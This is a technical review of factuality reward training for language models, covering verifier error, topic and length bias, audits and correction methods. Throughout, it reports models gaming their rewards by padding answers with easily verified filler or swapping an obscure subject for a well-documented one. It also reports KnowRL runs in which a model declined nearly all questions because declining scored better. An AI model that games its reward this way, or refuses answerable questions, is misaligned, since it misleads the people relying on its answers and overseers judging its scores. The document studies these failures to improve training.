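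The team controlled length in another method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. From the ten responses to each prompt, they chose the pair with the largest difference in precision among pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. The resulting model had a precision of 67.8% and 25.7 supported claims, slightly more than the untrained model. This suggests that the length of the selected responses mattered, although DPO differs from fine-tuning because it also learns from the rejected responses. The win rate fell to 37.8%, so matching the lengths did not keep the answers helpful.

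### Adding terms for detail and relevance

The reinforcement learning runs used smoothed precision, S/(T + 1), alone or with the bonuses for detail and relevance described earlier. The table gives averages over the six collections, where λ and μ are the weights of the detail and relevance bonuses.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
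| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't show a loss of detail from rewarding precision alone, although they warn that such a reward leads to shorter, less detailed answers. With this reward, total claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but only because unsupported claims fell by more than half, while supported claims increased. The increase is even larger if this run started from the fine-tuned model, as the main model did, since the fine-tuned model averaged only 17.5 supported claims.

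The added 1 in the denominator is probably too small to explain this. At an acceptance rate of 70%, going from 30 claims to 40 raises S/(T + 1) by less than 0.006. More likely, a model whose claims pass about 56% of the time can raise its score by adding any kind of fact that passes more often, including general facts that hardly anyone would dispute.

The last three rows, which all include the relevance term, show the effect of the detail bonus most clearly. As λ increases from 0 to 0.01 to 0.1, the average number of claims rises from 39.8 to 45.6 to 61.2. The reward formula is the only intended difference between these runs, so this is good evidence that the bonus makes answers longer. The win rate falls at each step, from 54.4% to 45.7%, while precision hardly changes.

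Relevance can change without a noticeable change in length. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points, but the number of claims barely changed. The run with the small detail bonus and no relevance term had the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate, and it produced the general, less relevant statements mentioned earlier. The published averages have no error bars, so small differences between rows may be due to chance, but the 10.9-point gain is large.

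Even the main model, which had the relevance term, may have moved towards easier facts on difficult prompts. On Factory-Hard, a set of prompts chosen to be challenging, its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2. Training on other prompts can't have taught the model many new facts about these subjects, so the added claims must have come mostly from what it had already learned, either as details it used to omit or as more general statements. Its win rate on this set was 47.1%, the lowest of the six.

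Some loss of detail is an improvement. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model gave a false founder and an invented number of annual emergency visits. The trained model left both out and, about the emergency department, wrote only that it is one of the city's busiest. It also gave the hospital's address twice, and the repeat could count as an extra supported claim if the extractor kept both copies.

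### Answers that change the subject

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly every claim passed verification, but few were about Wildes.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports similar answers from a reproduction of this training without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model wrote that it had no information on him and explained what garden designers do, and this answer had a smoothed precision of 0.93. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China (0.84), and when asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote a biography of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa (0.67).

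The relevance term is often too small to stop general answers from earning more reward than specific ones. Suppose an honest attempt at an obscure biography makes ten claims and three pass, while a general answer makes ten claims and nine pass. Their smoothed precisions are 0.27 and 0.82. If only the biography wins the relevance comparison, it gains 0.1, and the general answer still has more than twice its reward.

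These answers are consistent with topic bias, since the model replaced a poorly documented subject with a well-documented one. But the model may also have had almost no accurate information about Suarez. In that case, even a perfect verifier would create the same incentive, because it would reject the model's guesses about him and accept its general facts. Attributing the change to verifier errors would require evidence that the model could write true claims about Suarez and that the verifier tended to reject them. Neither study tested this.

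### Five training methods on the same model

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compares five published methods, all applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FLAME uses DPO with pairs ranked by precision, and FactAlign uses the F1@100 labels described earlier. FactGRPO is the paper's name for Chen and colleagues' method. KnowRL uses GRPO to reward correct short answers and refusals, and FAITH uses PPO to reward answers that fit an estimate of the model's knowledge. VeriScore checked every model's claims, and another language model classified each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. The table shows the results for 490 biographies.

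| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision with relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH's precision is high because its answers contain less than one claim on average. Before the relevance filter, no other method had higher precision than the untrained model, and KnowRL's was significantly lower.

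The models that wrote full biographies each made at least one filler claim (one that the evidence supports but that doesn't address the prompt) in 178 to 223 of their 490 responses, or 36% to 46%. FactGRPO's rate of 36% is at the low end of this range, although the paper presents it as a sign that the model exploits its reward.

Filler was also common before training. Calculations from the published averages show that the relevance filter removed about 12% of the untrained model's supported claims in biographies and 11% of FactGRPO's. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual instructions, it removed about 20% and 25%, respectively. These figures may show a small increase in filler on Alpaca-Fact, but they show none in biographies. The filter also overstates the amount of filler, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels, compared with 99% of its "relevant" ones.

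FactGRPO's average reward was higher for biographies with more filler claims, both with and without the relevance term. This is better evidence that the reward could encourage filler, though part of the relationship follows from the definitions, since every filler claim is a supported claim and so counts towards S. The relationship was also measured within one set of answers, so it doesn't show that training made the model write more filler.

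The reproduction was much too short to rule out the effects that Chen and colleagues reported. It ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In the first run, the average reward stayed almost flat and precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original work. A second run with the relevance term gave nearly the same results. That term made a large difference in Chen and colleagues' full-length training, so its lack of a clear effect here probably reflects the shorter training.

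### Lengths set before reinforcement learning

Results from before the reinforcement learning stage suggest that supervised fine-tuning led to KnowRL's long answers and FAITH's one-word answers, though the team attributes both to the rewards. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the KnowRL model averaged 30.6 claims per biography with a precision of 27.0%. Reinforcement learning changed these only to 29.8 claims and 28.1%. FAITH's biographies fell from an average of 274 words to three after fine-tuning on short answers, and stayed at three after reinforcement learning. In the appendix, the team also calls the short training answers the more direct explanation for FAITH.

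FactGRPO's answers also became shorter before reinforcement learning. On Alpaca-Fact, fine-tuning reduced them from 21.9 sentences to 14.8 and the supported claims from 19.8 to 17.1. The team fine-tuned on examples released by Chen and colleagues, each the top-scoring of ten responses. This independently confirms that imitating these examples shortens answers. A verifier also influenced this stage, by selecting the responses to imitate rather than through group advantages.

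A reward can still greatly affect length. KnowRL's correctness term gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If an attempt is correct with probability p, its expected reward is 3p − 1, so declining earns more whenever p is below two-thirds. In four runs of KnowRL's original setup, the model declined 97% to 100% of questions by the end, and average length fell from 344 tokens to 89. In a fifth run, which used the recommended fine-tuning stage and a lower learning rate, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. The correctness term had the same values in all five runs, so those values alone do not explain the high refusal rates in the first four.

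Word count and claim count can move in opposite directions. Training the small model gemma-2b with FactAlign shortened its average response from 705 words to 593 but raised the number of claims per 100 words from 7.7 to 10.0, so the number per response rose from roughly 54 to 59. Part of the change came from less repetition, as the share of responses that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and the model's F1@100 fell.

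### Rewards that ask for more facts

Li and colleagues trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, all starting from the same fine-tuned model, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. They compared the checklist reward described earlier with a reward based on FActScore, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, with and without an extra term for the number of claims. Recall in the next table uses a target of 32 supported claims for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact.

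| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 0.503 | 0.532 | 0.403 | 0.760 | – |
| FActScore | 0.472 | 0.647 | 0.406 | 0.780 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.652 | 0.757 | 70.3% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.663 | 0.597 | 0.668 | 0.783 | 79.3% |

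Adding the claim-count term raised recall on LongFact from 0.406 to 0.652, or from at least 26 supported claims per response to at least 42. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results for the detail bonus, even though the model, verifier and group size all differed.

The results for precision-like rewards are less consistent, and the same reward can make answers less informative on one kind of prompt but not on another. With FActScore rewards, recall fell on LongWiki but rose very slightly on LongFact and on the third benchmark, Factory, although Li and colleagues write that these rewards consistently sacrifice recall. Training the original Qwen model with only a reward based mainly on truthfulness gave a similar split. On LongWiki, recall dropped from 0.661 to 0.369 while precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724. On LongFact, recall rose slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633.

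The truthfulness reward comes from a separate model trained on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. Its training data excluded claims with too little evidence. Because this model scores claims without a search, failed searches during reinforcement learning can't explain the large fall in recall on LongWiki, although the model did make scoring errors.

With the checklist reward included, the original model's responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during training. The length penalty started at 850 tokens. The study's win rates are a poor measure of relevance because GPT-4.1 judged the answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, and a long answer with some filler could do well on both.

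### Teaching a model what to leave out

*Only Say What You Know* describes a method that makes answers far shorter without reinforcement learning. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of a model's reasoning, and the step is labeled reliable if a large enough share of its claims pass. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or softening anything that came from an unreliable step. The model learns to produce both the labels and the revised answers. Smaller models also learn from a larger one trained this way.

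For three Qwen3 models, this training made answers 56% to 63% shorter, while the reasoning before them shrank by only 3% to 13%. Average F1@K scores still rose by at least about five points, but F1@K doesn't penalize the loss of true claims above the target K.

To see how the labels affected length, the team randomly and independently reversed some of them before the model wrote its answer. Answers got longer when unreliable steps were relabeled "reliable" and shorter when reliable steps were relabeled "unreliable". Of these studies, this one comes closest to deliberately adding verifier errors and measuring their effect on length. It shows that even independent errors can change length if they all go in one direction. But the model had already learned to use the labels, so the experiment doesn't show what the same errors would teach a model during training.

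The same study trained models with a VeriScore reward and with Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward described earlier. For each of four models, the average scores under the two rewards were within 0.7 points of each other. The two formulas put very different pressure on length, but a combined score may not show the effect, because higher precision in shorter answers can offset lower recall.

### Correlated errors as a possible cause

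None of these experiments changed how strongly verifier errors cluster within a response while keeping the average error rate the same. Chen and colleagues' detail bonus changed the incentive for every accepted claim, true or false. Li and colleagues' switch from FActScore to their checklist changed the formula, the scoring model and the source of evidence together. *Only Say What You Know* reversed labels independently by design. Plesner and colleagues varied the clustering of errors in their programming experiment, but they used only three tests per response and didn't measure length or topic.

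Using a different verifier for the final test doesn't resolve the question either. Chen and colleagues took their gains under the original VeriScore as partial evidence that the model hadn't simply adapted to the verifier used in training. But both versions searched Google for evidence. If Google lacks pages on a subject, both will tend to reject true claims about it, and a model that has learned to avoid the subject will score well under both. The team didn't have people check the answers, and acknowledged that training may have adapted the model to VeriScore's quirks.

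## How can the bias be measured and corrected?

Training rewards can't reveal a verifier's bias, because they rise both when the model becomes more accurate and when it moves to topics where the verifier accepts claims more readily. Separating these two causes requires correct labels for the model's own claims. The human audit of VeriScore produced such labels, but it sampled at most one claim from each response, so it can't show which errors cluster or which cancel within a group.

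### An audit of the model's own answers

The following design would show both. The sample sizes are illustrative.

1. Pick 100 training prompts at random. Have the model write four responses to each, once before training and once at the end.
2. Extract the claims as in training, draw ten at random from each response, and record the topic of each.
3. Ask annotators to label each claim true, false or undecidable. They should not see the verdicts, and they should search beyond the evidence that the verifier retrieved.
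4. Compare the labels with the verdicts, and calculate the false-negative and false-positive rates for each topic and for short, medium and long responses.
5. Split the variance of the errors into parts that belong to the prompt, the response and the claim.
6. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

This takes 4,000 labels per round. If many claims are undecidable, the audit should report the error rates twice, counting these claims first as true and then as false.

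The second round is necessary because a verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the text. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. In one study from their survey, a verifier that judged answers without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. That study compared different models rather than following one model through training.

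To split the variance, take each verdict and subtract the verifier's average verdict on claims with the same label. The remainder is the claim's error. With ten claims per response and four responses per prompt,

variance of response averages within a prompt = response part + claim part ÷ 10

variance of prompt averages = prompt part + variance of response averages ÷ 4.

The table works backwards from invented measurements.

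| Variance of | Measured | Calculation | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims within a response | 0.130 | – | Claim: 0.130 |
| Response averages within a prompt | 0.028 | 0.028 − 0.130/10 | Response: 0.015 |
| Prompt averages | 0.027 | 0.027 − 0.028/4 | Prompt: 0.020 |

The prompt part largely cancels when the training program subtracts the group mean. The correlation that matters for comparing responses is therefore 0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.130), or 0.10. An audit with one response per prompt could not separate the prompt part from the response part. It would give a correlation of 0.035 ÷ 0.165, or 0.21, and make the comparisons look noisier than they are.

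The response part still includes both chance and bias. Repeating the calculation with separate averages for each topic shows how much of it is due to topic. If the response part fell from 0.015 to 0.005, topic would account for two-thirds of it, and the model could learn to exploit that share.

To calculate the confidence intervals in step 6, a program draws 100 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's responses and claims, and recalculates every result. It repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single claims would treat all 4,000 as independent. In the invented audit, the average error has a standard error of 0.016, but resampling claims would give 0.006, so the interval would be about 2.6 times too narrow. To measure a change during training, the program should keep each drawn prompt's responses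 from both rounds.

Spreading the same number of labels over more prompts reduces the standard error, which falls to 0.013 with 200 prompts and two responses each. Separating the parts requires at least two responses per prompt and at least two claims per response.

The labels also allow a direct test of the training signal. One can calculate each response's advantage from the verdicts and again from the labels on the same claims, then average the difference over all responses of a given length or topic. Noise alone would scatter these averages around zero, so a consistent shift away from zero indicates bias. In the earlier company example, the average difference would be +0.114 for responses about the product and −0.114 for those about the early years.

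### Paired tests of length and topic

Paired tests change one property of a response, such as length, without changing whether its claims are true. They are needed because long responses may also cover different topics or contain more false claims, so comparing ordinary responses can't isolate the effect of length.

The bias from response length can be measured by taking forty claims on one subject that annotators have confirmed as true and writing them up as responses of 10, 20 and 40 claims. Every response has a true precision of 1, so any consistent difference in score between lengths comes from the extractor, the verifier or the scoring formula. Choosing the claims for each response at random keeps well-known facts from being concentrated in the short one. A second version, in which a fifth of the claims contain a changed date or name, tests whether the verifier accepts false claims more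 often in long responses.

Topic bias can be measured with pairs of responses that have the same number of claims and the same share of planted errors, one about the product and one about the early years. If 80% of the claims are true, the company example's verifier would score them 0.77 and 0.57 on average. Twenty such pairs with twenty claims per response would measure this gap of 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.04, even with a correlation of 0.1 within responses. A few dozen pairs are therefore enough to find a large bias in a topic that someone has thought to test. The audit is still needed to find bias in other topics, and planted errors may be easier to detect than the model's own mistakes.

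### Equalizing the noise

Some corrections address only the noisier scores of short responses. Not dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the preference that this noise can create, as the calculations for one-claim answers showed. But any difference in expected scores between topics or lengths stays in the advantage.

Another option is to check the same number of claims in every response. If the program draws ten claims at random from each, a response's expected S/T stays the same, and so does its bias. This requires fewer checks but makes the scores of long responses noisier. For a forty-claim response with a true precision of 0.8 and the usual verifier, the score's standard deviation rises from 0.060 to about 0.144 when errors are independent, partly because the score now depends on which claims the program draws. The draw must be random because if the program always checked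 the first ten claims, a model could learn to open with safe facts and put its guesses later.

For all-or-nothing rewards, checking the same number of claims in every response removes a length bias. In the earlier example, where the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, all-true responses of any length would pass equally often. But the check would usually miss a single false claim in a long response.

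### Shrinking unreliable scores

Rather than discard information from long responses, the training program could trust short ones less. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The program moves each score towards the group mean, and moves it further when the score is less reliable:

shrunken advantage = w × (score − group mean)

w = true-score variance ÷ (true-score variance + error variance).

True-score variance is the variance the scores would have if all the verifier's noise averaged out. Suppose it is 0.01, and error variance is 0.146 per claim as in the earlier examples.

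| Claims | Weight, independent errors | Weight, rho = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

A forty-claim response that scores 0.10 above the group mean gets an advantage of +0.073 if errors are independent but only +0.036 with the correlation. A ten-claim response with the same score gets +0.041 if errors are independent and +0.026 with the correlation. Using the independent-error weights when errors are correlated would therefore overstate how much more trustworthy the long response is.

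Shrinkage reduces the influence of noise but doesn't remove bias. In the company example, the less accurate response has an expected advantage of +0.039, and a weight of 0.73 reduces that to +0.028, which still has the wrong sign. Shrinkage also creates its own length preference. For the same score, a longer response gets a larger reward if it scores above the group mean and a larger penalty if it scores below. A model whose detailed answers usually score above the mean would learn to write more, and one whose detailed answers usually score below it would learn to write less.

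The weights also require an estimate of the true-score variance. Subtracting the expected error variance from the observed score variance gives an estimate, but the observed variance of four scores typically differs from its expected value by about 80%, so it is safer to estimate a single value from many prompts. If every response in a group has the same weight, dividing by the standard deviation afterwards cancels the shrinkage.

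### Correcting for known error rates

If the verifier's error rates are known, one can reverse their effect on the score. The expected score is FPR + J × p, so

estimated precision = (score − FPR) ÷ J.

In the company example, the false-positive rate is 5% for both topics, and J is 0.90 for the product and 0.65 for the early years.

| Response | Score | True precision | Corrected with topic rates | Corrected with pooled rates |
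|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, about the product | 0.680 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| B, about the early years | 0.6025 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Correcting the scores with topic-specific rates recovers the true values on average. Correcting them with pooled rates, which set the verifier's acceptance rate for true claims at 82.5% on both topics, leaves the less accurate response ahead and widens its lead from 0.08 to 0.10. The pooled correction can never change a ranking, because it subtracts one constant from every score and divides every result by another. It only makes every advantage larger in Dr. GRPO, and it has no effect in GRPO.

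The topic rates needn't be exact. If the other rates are correct, response B comes out ahead as long as the estimated false-negative rate for the early years is above about 16%, roughly half the true rate of 30%. If errors are independent, a sample of 400 true and 100 false claims from one topic would usually give an estimate of J within about 10% of its true value. Correlated errors would require a larger sample. False claims are harder to collect because an accurate model writes few of them.

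For a response with several topics, the program can correct each verdict separately and then average. An accepted claim about the early years counts as (1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65, or 1.46, and an accepted claim about the product as 1.06. If a classifier mistakes a true claim about the product for one about the early years, the claim scores 1.38 on average instead of 1. A model could learn to exploit this by writing about the product in words that suggest history, so the audit would also have to check the classifier during training. Dividing by J also increases the noise, most of all on topics where the verifier is worst at separating true claims from false ones.

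### What the correction experiments found

El Mansouri and colleagues applied this formula in runs with deliberately flipped rewards. They also tested it with existing reward models, which are trained to grade answers, and estimated each model's error rates from a fifth of the training data. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics with Dr. GRPO before and after the correction.

| Reward errors (FPR, FNR) | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
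|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| Added (10%, 20%) | 69.4% → 71.2% | 59.8% → 71.0% |
| Added (40%, 50%) | 48.4% → 56.3% | 35.0% → 38.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (estimated 2%, 39%) | 70.9% → 73.2% | 52.5% → 59.2% |

In programming, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

The formula uses one pair of rates for all prompts, so in Dr. GRPO it multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model. Weakening the penalty directly might have brought some of the same gains. With the lighter added errors, the corrected Llama run scored more than five points higher than the run without errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, but chance differences between runs could also explain the gap.

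Their GRPO results give an idea of how large such differences can be. They show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the formula's effect, so their full method also replaces that standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without verifier errors. The full method raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. They also ran the formula alone, with the usual division, which by their own argument should match the uncorrected run. Its accuracy was 3.7 points lower than the uncorrected run's with the first reward model and 0.8 points higher with the second. If those differences are due to chance, the full method's gains of under three points are weak evidence that it helps.

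Their method of estimating the error rates would also be risky for factuality training, because they created wrong answers by changing the numbers in correct ones. A reward model may catch these artificial mistakes at a different rate than the trained model's own mistakes, so the audit above uses the trained model's own claims.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* calls this formula a backward correction and adds a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). Accepted answers get a weight of FNR, and rejected answers get FNR − 1. With a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer's average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.70, or −J. On average, correct answers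 have no effect on the update and wrong answers push the model away from them, which is the same direction as with perfect verdicts. Subtracting the group mean from these weights would undo the correction, because they differ from the raw verdicts only by a constant.

The program estimates the false-negative rate during training by sending a random 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. If the first verifier accepts 60 answers and the second overturns two of the sampled rejections, the estimate is 20 wrong rejections among 80 correct answers, or 25%. This assumes that the first verifier accepts hardly any wrong answers.

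Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, this method scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher on average than training with the uncorrected rule-based checker. Sending rejections to the second verifier without applying the correction lowered the average for three of the four models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* also tested errors that depended on format, setting the false-negative rate at 5% for standard answers and 45% for unusual ones. Average accuracy was 17.6% without correction, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrected runs also skipped the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction or establish that pooled rates can handle systematic errors. The result also may not carry over to topic bias, because a model can switch to the standard format without changing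 its answer but can avoid a topic bias only by changing what it writes about.

Both papers assume class-conditional noise, another name for the random errors described earlier. Topic bias breaks this assumption. The forward-correction paper shows that the remaining bias then depends on how strongly the verifier's errors correlate with features of the response that training can change. It recommends improving the verifier as well if superficial features predict its decisions.

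A study by Zhu and Kang, described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, violated the assumption in a different way. Some questions had wrong reference answers that matched mistakes the model tended to make, so one particular wrong answer always passed on those questions. The forward correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped. A claim verifier could have a similar problem if many web pages repeat a misconception that the model has also learned.

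None of these experiments used rates that differed by topic or a score averaged over claims, so the topic-specific correction in the table above is untested as a training method.

### Controlling for length

Regression is a simple way to control for length. The program fits a straight line to the scores against the number of claims and uses each response's distance from the line as its advantage. The next table shows the results of this and two other controls for the invented group of four responses from the first section.

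| Response | Dr. GRPO advantage | Regression on the scores | Correction from a paired test | Multiplicative rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 8 claims | +0.125 | +0.066 | +0.101 | +0.190 |
| B, 12 claims | 0 | −0.039 | −0.016 | +0.043 |
| C, 20 claims | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.057 |
| D, 40 claims | −0.075 | +0.024 | −0.035 | −0.176 |

The fitted line falls by about 0.005 per claim. Regression treats this whole decline as error, so D goes from the lowest advantage to the second highest. This correction is right if the verifier wrongly rejected a larger share of the true claims in longer responses. But if longer responses contained a larger share of false claims, regression rewards D for padding. The scores alone can't show which is the case, and four points are far too few to fit a reliable line.

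The paired length test provides a better slope because it holds the truth of the claims fixed. Suppose it shows that the score falls by 0.002 per claim when every claim is true. Adding back only that much gives the values in the fourth column, where D is still below average but no longer last. This removes the measured length bias and keeps the rest of the difference, which may be real. The correction doesn't remove topic bias unless the test includes the same mix of topics as the responses.

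Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, propose a different control, GR³, for rewards that make answers too long. It multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

new reward = reward × 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length in the group).

The usual alternative is to subtract a length penalty. A model can then raise its reward by giving a short answer, even a bad one, and in their experiments this led to very short answers and a lower task reward. Multiplication prevents this because a reward of zero stays zero at any length. They chose α by looking for the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage, and their main choice was 0.33.

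GR³ worked well in chat, where the reward model favours long answers. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark from 77.2 to 90.6, but doubled its average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR³ raised the score to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. On a competition mathematics test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR³ scored 60.1% using about 7,900 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,100 tokens under GRPO. On a programming test, the same model's score fell from 42.4 to 41.6, while its responses became about a third shorter.

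GR³ suits factuality rewards that favour length, but it increases the bias of those that favour brevity. The last column of the table applies it to plain precision, with α = 0.33 and length measured in claims. D's disadvantage more than doubles, although D has the most accepted claims. F1@20 ranked D first, but adding GR³ would put the twenty-claim response C first. Wrong rejections also weaken the length control, because they lower scores, and a response scoring 0.2 loses only a quarter as much from extra length as one scoring 0.8. Filler would therefore reduce the reward least on subjects where the verifier rejects true claims most often.

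The method can also penalize good detailed answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a correct response may get a negative advantage if it is longer than average and most responses in its group earn the maximum reward. They drop groups in which every response earns the maximum. Equally accurate biographies would seldom get identical precision scores, so this filter would rarely apply, and the most detailed biography would usually be penalized.

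### Keeping several rewards apart

Length, detail and relevance can instead be separate rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information when it adds such rewards before normalizing them. Suppose there are two rewards worth one point each, and one of two responses earns neither. The GRPO advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other response earns one point or both (with G − 1 in the standard deviation). GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results, so the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41 when the other response earns both points. It then rescales the advantages over the whole training batch.

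In mathematics training with a length limit, GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3 points for one model and 2.3 for another, and kept more responses within the limit. Liu and colleagues tried dropping the standard deviation when training a model to use external tools. Correctness improved about as much as with GDPO, but the model failed to learn the required format. So this remedy for unequal noise can keep a model from learning one part of a reward that has several.

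Separate normalization prevents a term with a large spread from dominating the others. It doesn't correct any verdict, and like GRPO it gives noise full influence when all the responses are equally accurate. It also changes what the weights mean. The detail bonus λ × log(1 + S) has the same normalized value whether λ is 0.01 or 0.1, so the weight must be applied after normalization. In the group of four, equal weights for precision and detail would give D +0.55 and A +0.52, which would cancel A's lead in precision even if A really were the more accurate response.

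Liu and colleagues find that changing the reward weights often fails when one reward is much easier to obtain than another. They get better results by giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. A factuality reward could similarly reward detail only if precision is at least 0.70, which would discourage padding with rejected claims. But verifier noise would then affect which responses reach the threshold. Assuming independent errors, a response with an expected score of 0.66 would reach it about 56% of the time with ten claims but only about a third of the time with forty, so the shorter response would receive the detail reward more often without being more accurate.

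### Better evidence

Finding the missing evidence corrects the verifier's mistakes directly, whereas all the methods so far adjust scores afterward. Most of VeriScore's errors seem to be wrong rejections, so the most efficient approach is to check only rejected claims against a second source, such as a newspaper archive or a specialist database.

Suppose the second check in the company example recovers half of the wrongly rejected true claims on each topic and accepts 5% of the false claims it sees. The verifier would then accept 97.5% of true claims about the product, 85% of true claims about the early years and just under 10% of false claims. The expected scores become 0.71 for response A and 0.74 for response B, so B, the more accurate response, scores higher. The gap is only 0.025, compared with a true gap of 0.15. The first verifier rejects 32% of A's claims and about 40% of B's, so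 a group of four forty-claim responses would need roughly 58 extra checks.

Rechecking rejections can't correct wrong acceptances, and it adds more of them. That may be why the second verifier lowered accuracy for three of the four models in the mathematics experiments when the team used it without the correction. The source must also be independent. Another model that reads the same search results will share many of the first one's mistakes, as the judge panels did, and it can't supply a page the search missed.

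Even large improvements in a verifier may bring only small gains in training. Gupta and Joshi describe three mathematics studies:

| Second verifier | Gain in accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| A small model that reviews rejections | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per training step |
| A rule followed by a model | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| A much more accurate classifier | 0.8 points | Not given |

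Claim checking would cost more, because each second check needs a new search.

Using excellent evidence only occasionally saves money but may not be enough. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker every ten steps meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the perfect checker every two steps, and even then the models still produced the rewarded pattern. A small amount of expensive evidence may be more useful in the audit, because the model can't adapt to gaps in a source that training never uses.

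A relevance check deals with filler, which better evidence would only make easier to verify. The program can ask a language model whether each supported claim addresses the prompt, then leave irrelevant claims out of S but keep them in T, so that they lower the score as rejected claims do. This takes another model call per claim, or one longer call per response, and introduces new errors. At the 12% removal rate and 45% error rate from the comparison of five training methods, about 5% of all supported claims would lose their credit unfairly. If the relevance model treats a company's early years as background, it would penalize the same topic as the search engine.

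Even a perfect relevance check would not remove the topic bias in the company example, because the product and the early years are both relevant. A prompt that asks for equal coverage of both topics would help, because most of the bias would then cancel in the group comparison. But the developer would have to decide in advance what a good answer should cover, and the model would get no practice at making that choice.
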